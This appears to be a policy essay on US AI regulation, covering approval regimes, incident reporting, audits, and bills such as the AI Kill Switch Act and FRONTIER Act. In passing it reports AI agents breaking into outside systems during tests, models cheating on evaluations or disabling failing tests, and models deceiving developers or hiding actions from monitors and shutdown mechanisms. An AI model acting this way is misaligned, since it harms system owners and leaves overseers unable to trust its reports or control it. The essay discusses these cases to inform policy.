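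The comparison with transistors is weak in one respect, because frontier models are particular products with owners and release dates, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them. SB 53 identifies them by computing power and revenue without regulating the restaurant's ordering system. But Ball is right that generality makes approval harder. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, so a reviewer can weigh its benefits for those patients against its side effects. People use the same AI model for homework, contracts and chemistry, so a reviewer would have no single use to judge it by.

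Tegmark's answer is to list the outcomes society will not accept, such as help with bioweapons or loss of control, and to make the company show that its model will not cause them. He would sort systems into classes, with hardly any requirements for translation software and strict ones for the most capable models. This approach would keep the reviewer's job manageable if the list stayed short. Ball expects the list to grow, because workers and companies threatened by AI would press for additions such as a ban on models that cause job losses.

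Ball would rather regulate uses, particularly where an attacker has to act in the physical world. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is trying to assemble a dangerous virus, and he worked on that policy in government. This argument is strong in biology, where an attacker still needs materials whatever a model tells them, but much weaker in computer security, where a model can carry out the whole attack itself. In the Hugging Face case, a developer was running a test, so there was no customer or use to regulate.

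In other industries, governments regulate both products and the people who use them. The FDA approves drugs, and states license the doctors who prescribe them. The FAA certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines. A legislator could consistently support both DNA screening and a duty on model developers.

AI models also differ from food, drugs and aircraft because they produce speech. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay on Substack, argues that a drug-style approval process looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on expression before it is published. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that officials could use their power over such a product to retaliate against a company, citing the June action against Anthropic. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a model produces. The objection is strongest against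 a system that lets officials reject models at their discretion. It has little force against requirements to report break-ins or protect models from theft.

The hardest objection to answer is that no accepted test can show a model to be safe. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested that future models should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that followed in June ruled out mandatory approval. Requiring proof of safety would also go further than other regulators do. As Ball explained, the FAA requires a manufacturer to show that parts and systems meet specific standards, not to prove that a plane will never crash. AI has few such standards.

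Drug trials work partly because a pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, so doctors can estimate how often a side effect will occur. An AI model may behave differently in testing than in use. The non-profit evaluator METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Users also search for the rare prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so average results are a poor guide to the worst case.

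Tegmark replies that the burden of proof should fall on the company. If it cannot show that a system is controllable, it has to wait, and he would accept a wait of 20 years for superintelligence. His position is consistent, but it means that a safety standard works as a ban where the science is missing. That may seem reasonable to someone who thinks superintelligence could end humanity, but someone who mainly worries about hacking will want to know how many useful models would be delayed. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which makes the case for requiring approval of frontier models, lists several measures that governments should pursue first.

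### Which rules could carry over now

Incident reporting doesn't require a theory of what makes a model safe, because a company only has to describe what happened. But the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois are too narrow to be of much use. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the laws' four categories of reportable incidents require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only outside a test designed to elicit the deception and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. At an August hearing, a California official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold".

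That gap was partly deliberate. Late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. Arnold and Llerena would instead have companies report events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous abilities or expose a security failure. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice first and a full account once the emergency is over.

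Inspection could also work for AI if inspectors examined the laboratory rather than the model. They could check whether a test environment really has no route to the internet, who can copy a model, and whether anyone responds when an alarm goes off. These are ordinary computer-security questions, and the problem at OpenAI was that a test environment did have a route to the internet.

Outside audits of AI developers are nearly ready, and California legislators have twice tried to require them. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits, but delayed the requirement to give AI auditors, a "nascent industry" in the words of the California Assembly analysis, time to grow. The final version of SB 53 requires large developers only to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

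After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mission Local reported that OpenAI restricted them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A law could let auditors decide what to examine. They could then establish whether a company had kept its promises, though not whether those promises were enough to make the model safe.

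Setting a pass mark for the model itself requires new measurement science. That science is furthest along in computer security, because testers can directly observe whether a model breaks into a system. An article in Just Security argues that although the June executive order rejects an FDA for AI, it builds much of what a mandatory system would need by creating a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability. Approval might therefore become practical one danger at a time. Setting a pass mark for loss of control would be much harder, because a model that had learned to recognize tests could do well on all of them.

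Several supporters of the current state laws see them as a way to gather the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) warns that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. It favours making companies disclose their practices while governments develop the ability to check them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But California's incident reports missed the most important fact of the year, and this approach can work only if the disclosures contain such facts.

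Congress banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs in 1906, required evidence of safety in 1938 and demanded proof of effectiveness in 1962. Ball expects AI standards to mature in a similar way, over "the next decade, or maybe even more". When Tegmark asked whether that might be after superintelligence arrives, Ball said it might.

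## Objections to binding rules, and the replies

Comparing AI with food and drugs does not show what binding rules would achieve in practice. The economic case for them starts with incentives. A developer decides how much to spend on safety, but other people suffer much of the harm if it spends too little.

### Why a company might spend too little on safety

Claude models broke into real computer systems in four incidents during security tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the test online. The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part, so any cost they bore was an externality, the economic term for a cost that falls on outsiders.

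Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. The testing prevents $100 million of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But if courts would make the developer pay only a tenth of the damage, testing saves the company just $10 million on average, and it has a financial reason to skip the test. Stronger liability would narrow the gap, though not for the pandemic-sized disasters Ball described.

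Customers are badly placed to correct this. They can check whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would resist a determined bioterrorist. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's assessment, describes an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had missed the gap, so its customers had little chance of finding it. Even a well-informed customer may not want to pay extra to protect strangers.

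A developer that delays a model for safety may lose business to a rival that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" and adds that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. He presumably means antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. A rule that binds every company removes this disadvantage. It would also hold Anthropic's rivals to practices that Anthropic already follows, so Amodei, its chief executive, has an interest in such a rule.

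Companies sometimes slow down on their own. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing a stage of training after the recent incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts two pauses in training at OpenAI between July and late September. Amodei also believes in a "race to the top". He writes that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible for practices that are easy to copy, though much less so for those that require a company to give up several months of a lead.

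### How well companies have kept their promises

Voluntary cooperation has given outsiders real access to AI companies. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It had begun working with them by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

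Promises to stop, or to give up something valuable, have fared worse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, but the third version dropped this commitment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of complaints. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, along with Amodei's reply that the company needed flexibility. OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, and disbanded the team less than a year later. These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they illustrate the basic weakness of a voluntary commitment, which is that a company can withdraw it when it becomes burdensome.

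California tried to solve this by making a developer's published safety framework enforceable. Calvin's list suggests one way around the law. He complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. If his description is right, enforcement gave the company a reason to promise less, though Amodei also defends this document as necessary for flexibility.

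### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training.

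The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This directly supports the claim that buyers cannot judge safety. It is also a reason to worry about future models, because limited capability will stop being reassuring as models improve.

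The review was limited because METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report and the company could veto or redact what they wrote, though it did neither. The next month, Anthropic did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and saying it could help other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

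Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's published criticism suggests that it is not deferential, but Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, and only a law could give an AI evaluator the same security.

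### What happened after SB 53 took effect

Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented SB 53 as a "trust, but verify" law. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* reports that when Governor Newsom signed it, Anthropic called it strong and workable, while other companies and investors warned of a patchwork of state rules.

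| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opponents: state rules would conflict | New York and Illinois passed similar laws, though reporting deadlines differ |
| Opponents: state safety rules would hold back new models | Leading developers kept releasing models; the best-known delays, in June, followed federal action |
| Supporters: the state would learn about serious incidents | Officials found that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold |
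| Supporters: employees could safely raise alarms | Late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection |

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, attributes the reporting gap to the law's focus on actual harm and reports that Wiener has since called it a mistake. Before the law took effect, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the final text had weakened the whistleblower safeguards critics wanted.

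The public cannot yet see how many incidents companies reported. California exempts those reports from its public records law, and the state's first anonymized summary is due by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The first year suggests that a light disclosure law does little harm to the industry, but it provides almost no evidence about stricter rules, because California has not tried them.

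### Lost innovation and costs for small firms

Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, opposes comprehensive federal regulation. In *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), he calls regulation "the foe of innovation and economic growth" and argues that existing law already deters abuse. His evidence includes a Justice Department investigation into landlords who allegedly used algorithms to fix rents. Some Democrats have shared his concern, including eight members of Congress from California who asked Newsom in 2024 to veto Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047.

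Abbott wrote two years before AI agents broke into other companies' systems unprompted, and a case like that has no equivalent of the landlord.

The innovation objection is more persuasive when it concerns lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. If he is right, a rule that delays medical research by a year will cause deaths. The people who die will be hard to identify, so legislators may give them too little weight.

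Whether rules cost that much depends on their form. Good figures for the cost of complying with SB 53 are hard to find, but a rough estimate is possible because the law's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If such a company needed twenty extra employees at $500,000 each, it would spend $10 million a year. That is less than 2% of its revenue, and far less for the leading developers. The law also sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, which could help researchers and start-ups.

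Rules on applications, the products that companies build with AI, would burden small firms more than rules on models would, because thousands of small companies make applications and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Yet *How should AI be regulated?* recounts that the machine-learning pioneer Andrew Ng, like Ball, prefers rules on applications. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, to the cost of a typical €170,000 system, not counting any outside check.

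Small firms could still suffer indirectly. Many of them build on open-weight models, and a developer cannot stop people who download such a model from removing its safeguards. The technology writer Timothy Lee argued that SB 1047 would have discouraged companies like Meta from releasing open models by making them liable for the consequences. SB 53 creates no such liability. A licensing law might also discourage open releases, since officials could reasonably refuse to approve a model that its developer cannot withdraw after release.

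### China moving ahead

Amodei wants binding rules but cites China as a main reason not to pause. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In early December he repeated that he would accept only a verifiable, global pause that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He put the chance of China joining at "very low" but said "we should try", AsiaOne reported in *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China* (2026).

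Newsweek reported that Amodei wants to slow China down with chip export controls, much tighter laboratory security and a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. In this view, the American lead provides time to work on safety. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore favors pausing as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

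The plan could let Chinese companies catch up during the talks. Under Amodei's plan, if he is wrong about the time needed, the United States would win the race but still lose control of what it built. The disagreement is mainly about how long the safety research will take, which nobody can measure yet.

The China argument is weaker against most proposed rules because they are much milder than a pause. Reporting a break-in takes a company very little time. Security requirements protect an American lead, since a rival that steals a model gets the benefit of the research without paying for it. Beijing is also open to some cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China.

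### Rules written by the largest companies

Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who leaves office in January, objects that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who pass those laws. He was responding to Amodei's announced plan to push for strong AI guardrails. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," Massie wrote in a post that Newsweek quotes.

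Anthropic circulated a draft bill to Congress that leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that it would also have made it enormously hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened California's SB 53 before it passed. Amodei maintains that Anthropic argued for a stronger version.

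People who warn about regulatory capture often worry that big companies may welcome expensive rules that small competitors cannot afford. Revenue thresholds are a reasonable defence against that. The evidence from California points to the opposite danger, that companies will remove the parts of a law that would have constrained them. That is a reason to read a bill closely and check who drafted it and what it repeals, but a poor reason to prefer no bill, since many companies lobby for that outcome.

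Massie's own solution is a president and cabinet willing to break the cycle. But companies can also lobby the executive branch, and the public can at least read a bill, while it can't read the administration's testing framework.

### Laws that are out of date on arrival

Lee also criticized the thresholds in SB 1047. The bill first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and later used a training cost of $100 million. He expected cheaper models to match the performance of models above the threshold, which would leave dangerous models outside the law. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 figure, so the criticism applies to it too. Its definition of a reportable incident became outdated even faster, failing its first major test within seven months.

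Supporters reply that legislators can update a law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. The legislature may move faster. On the first day of its new session in December, members introduced bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

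Voluntary standards go out of date as well. Anthropic's best tests of whether AI can automate research have become too easy to be informative, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes revised thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. A company can make such revisions in weeks, but it can also make them in its own favour, whereas a legislature would have to debate the changes in public.

Careful drafting can make rules last longer. For example, the broader reporting duty that Arnold and Llerena propose will still make sense when 10^26 operations is a modest amount of computing. Rules on how fast AI may improve itself will probably become outdated quickly, because researchers still disagree about how to measure that speed.

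### Officials without expertise

Parekh compares governments to a deer in the headlights because they debate and draft rules while the technology moves on. Cotra, a researcher who thinks outside evaluation is valuable, makes a more serious objection that talk of "auditing" companies may put "the cart before the horse", because there is no accepted test for loss of control. Better-qualified officials would also lack such a test.

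But governments can hire capable people. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 and published an incident report about what the agents did during the tests. The incident shows that public testing carries risks, but also that civil servants can do technical work on a frontier model. In the United States, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at the California office that receives incident reports. Companies recruit from the same small group. Ziosi and colleagues list one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has joined OpenAI.

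This dispute is largely about budgets and recruitment, and a bill can address it by funding staff. Cotra's difficulty calls instead for making companies disclose more of the evidence behind their safety claims. Independent researchers could then develop the methods that auditors need.

### Government power over speech and research

The Cato Institute's warning that officials could use AI rules to punish a company is more serious when the rules cover research. Amodei's outline for federal legislation includes "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over designing better AI. To enforce them, officials would need to know what experiments a company was running and perhaps forbid some. A government could misuse that knowledge to favour one company or steer research towards its own ends.

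Disclosure rules raise a milder version of the concern, since the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. American courts generally give lawmakers more room to require factual statements from businesses than to ban speech in advance.

The government can intervene even if legislators pass no AI safety law, as the June export controls on Anthropic's models showed. A well-drafted law could reduce official discretion by requiring a published standard, written reasons and a quick court hearing. Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's draft shows that this is hard to get right, because protections against a vindictive official also slow down an honest one in an emergency. People who fear the state more than the technology will want strong protections, and research on AI models cannot show that they are wrong.

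### Making society more resilient

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that both AI companies and their fiercest critics pay too much attention to the models. They accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations change slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. They want to reform institutions and make resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, central to managing the risks.

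They oppose simply defending current arrangements. If AI speeds up drug discovery, they would ask how to make clinical trials faster too. They also think it is a serious mistake to resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would therefore remove some regulations and change others.

Advocates of resilience base their case partly on a prediction that highly capable models will remain widely available. If so, a rule that binds a few leading companies would protect the public only until others caught up, whereas a hospital with secure systems is safer no matter who built the model used in an attack. Much of the work of securing such systems remains undone. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

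The approach depends on having enough time. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that agents produced in their test. Amodei, by contrast, believes that self-improvement has already begun and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Repeated tests of the kind Kapoor and colleagues plan should show who is closer to the truth.

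Resilience and binding rules are compatible. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time, and some resilience measures would themselves be binding rules, such as requiring water companies to be able to run their plants by hand. But legislators have limited time and money, and those who accept the argument for resilience would spend more of both on hospitals and power grids.

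### Facts, and how much risk to accept

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Companies could publish what compliance costs them, and states could show whether they can hire inspectors and keep definitions current. Disputes about a pause or mandatory approval are harder because they also depend on how people weigh likely losses against a small chance of disaster.

Suppose a rule would delay medical advances by a year, causing 2 million deaths, and would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save 8 million lives on average, so a person who goes by averages would support the rule. Someone else could accept both numbers and still refuse to let 2 million people die to prevent something that would probably never happen. If the true reduction were 0.01 points, which no existing test can distinguish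 from 0.1, it would save 800,000 lives on average, and a person who goes by averages would oppose the rule.

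## Choosing what to ask a legislator for

A legislator can act on a worry about AI only by taking a particular step, such as signing a bill or writing to an agency. "Please make AI safe" leaves the choice of step to an office that may have no view on the subject. "Please cosponsor H.R. 9917" is a request the office can accept or refuse, and the constituent can check later which it did. Campaigners call this one specific action "the ask". In Congress it usually takes one of four forms:

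- Cosponsor a named bill. Any member can do this, but only in their own chamber. Bills numbered H.R. start in the House and bills numbered S. start in the Senate, so a senator cannot cosponsor H.R. 9917.
- Vote for or against a bill or amendment. This suits a bill that is close to a vote.
- Request a hearing. The committee's chair decides whether to hold one, but any member can write to the chair to ask.
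- Question an agency. Any member can send a department written questions, and members of the committee that oversees it can also question its officials in person.

A legislator can question an agency without passing a new law. For example, without taking a position on regulation, a legislator could ask the White House which models its unpublished testing framework covers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

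The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill, is a good worked example because it is bipartisan and only 15 pages long. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

The bill applies to companies that pass two tests. A company must offer customers an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, and must have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. California's SB 53 counts all of a developer's revenue, so a rich company with an unpopular new model could be covered by the state law but not by this bill. The bill also covers companies that build products on someone else's model, if they earn enough from those products. The Cybersecurity and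 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would have to update both tests within 90 days and every year after that.

DHS could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". There are four kinds, and they count only if they happen outside structured testing:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
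- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It gives serious examples, such as a model disobeying instructions in a context involving critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. But the definition introduces these examples with the word "including", so it also covers milder cases. Read literally, it would cover a coding assistant that secretly disables a failing test so that its work looks finished. Companies might have to report thousands of such cases, or decide for themselves which ones matter.

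Yet the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the incident began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill excludes structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. CISA could not easily fix this, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and systems but not the definition of an incident. A supporter could therefore reasonably ask a legislator to seek an amendment as well as cosponsor the bill.

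#### What DHS could do

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. After a covered incident, the secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps, in consultation with the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Department of Homeland Security would verify compliance and report to Congress.

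The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The request would fail if DHS did not answer it within five days. The request would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiration date for orders.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Lieu's office, describes a power to slow or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the bill is narrower because DHS must wait for an incident, but also broader because the incident need not have hurt anyone.

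#### Testing, reports and penalties

The bill does not require a company to test a model before releasing it. A constituent whose main concern is unsafe releases should ask for a different bill.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, the same as California's standard deadline and much longer than the 72 hours New York will allow. This could delay use of the emergency power, since DHS might not learn of an emergency until two weeks after the company did. The public would not see the reports, because the bill exempts them from federal and state public-records laws.

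The maximum penalty is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. A company that ignored a shutdown order for 30 days could owe $600 million, far above California's maximum for a single violation. A company would owe nothing for a trivial violation it corrected within 30 days.

#### Supporters and critics

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes two supporters of the bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "commonsense safeguard". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said no law guarantees that companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. The AI Policy Network also backs the bill, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*.

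Steinhauser is right about the law, but companies can already switch off models that run on their own servers, as Anthropic did in June. The bill would probably change more by requiring incident reports and setting out a legal procedure for shutdowns. It would do little about a model that had copied itself to someone else's computers, or about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

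In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, written for the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) objects that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the power, since DHS would have to find that an incident had occurred and explain itself to Congress. But loss of control is defined so loosely that an official looking for a pretext could probably find one, and the company would have to obey before a judge reviewed the case.

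TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that shutdown orders could disrupt companies that rely on these models. The bill partly addresses this concern. When writing the rules, DHS would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but it would not have to act on either.

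### How the other proposals compare

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Penalties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Require a shutdown capability and incident reports; let DHS order a shutdown | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for breaking emergency-order rules | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
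| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until a new department sets rules; then require approval before release | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" | Unveiled on 23 September, without a number |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require published safety frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports; add licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Introduced in the House; sponsor has outlined a revision |
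| Joint Committee on AI | Slotkin (Democrat) | Create one committee from both chambers to handle AI bills and oversee the industry | None | Proposed on 7 December |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents | None | Introduced in the House in September |

#### Banning superintelligence

The bill from Sanders and Casar is by far the most restrictive and would require licensing in the strict sense. Companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical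 or biological weapons. Some existing models might meet that description, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

Supporters of Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence include employees of the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Steinhauser, who praised the Kill Switch Act, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but said a "more measured approach" was necessary. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

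Descriptions of the ban differ on whether it covers a model that only equals human ability. The summary by Sanders and Casar uses the wording "match or exceed", which would cover such a model, but Cappelletti describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability. Anyone asking a legislator to cosponsor the bill should check which wording the final text uses.

#### Audits and standards

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the strongest current bill for someone who wants outsiders to check AI companies. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it did. SB 53 lets a company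 write a vague framework, but under the *FRONTIER Act* a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements.

A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over those three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, including for models it used only internally. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not veto it first, as Anthropic could have done with METR's review. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had checked turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

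The hard part is deciding what standard a model must meet. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet measure that risk well, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A model with a considerable chance of causing a disaster could also pass if its promised benefits were large enough.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules are stricter than the Kill Switch Act's. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and loss of control of a model would count even if it happened during a test and hurt nobody. But the bill's list of definitions does not explain what "loss of control" means.

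A supporter of audits might hesitate to back the bill mainly because it would preempt state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, Representative Lori Trahan published an outline on 19 November of a revised version that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones. No bill text had followed by the end of that month. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would also let states go further. A constituent who cares about state laws could ask a member to support the FRONTIER Act only if the new text matches Trahan's outline.

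An older Senate bill, Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would make developers take part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Congress.wiki. The bill has its own definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", so a constituent who uses that phrase should also name the bill.

#### Light-touch bills

The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards, to publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that companies could ignore them. S. 3952 would create standards, metrics and evaluation tools, and support AI research and innovation. FastDemocracy's *S 3952* (2026) lists the bill as being in the Senate Commerce Committee since February.

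These bills suit people who think binding rules are premature. They could also help people who eventually want such rules, because auditors need standards to audit against. But a member who cosponsors one can truthfully claim to have acted on AI safety without having supported any requirement on companies, so an advocate of binding rules should make clear that cosponsoring is not enough.

### A new committee, and a caucus to join

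In an interview reported in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan said she wants Congress to reorganize itself first, by creating a bipartisan committee drawn from both chambers and modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. She also called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centres and sales of powerful chips to China. A constituent who supports the committee but opposes the pause should say so.

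Slotkin (2026) wrote that the committee should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight". No committee can pass a law by itself, since both chambers have to vote. But the atomic energy committee was unusually powerful for a joint committee because it could send bills directly to both chambers. Its nine members from each chamber developed expertise in a secretive and technical field. Congress abolished it in 1977, after critics complained for years that it promoted the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee. A joint committee on AI could come to promote the AI industry, since lobbyists would have fewer people to win over.

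Other proposals would give a new committee a different form:

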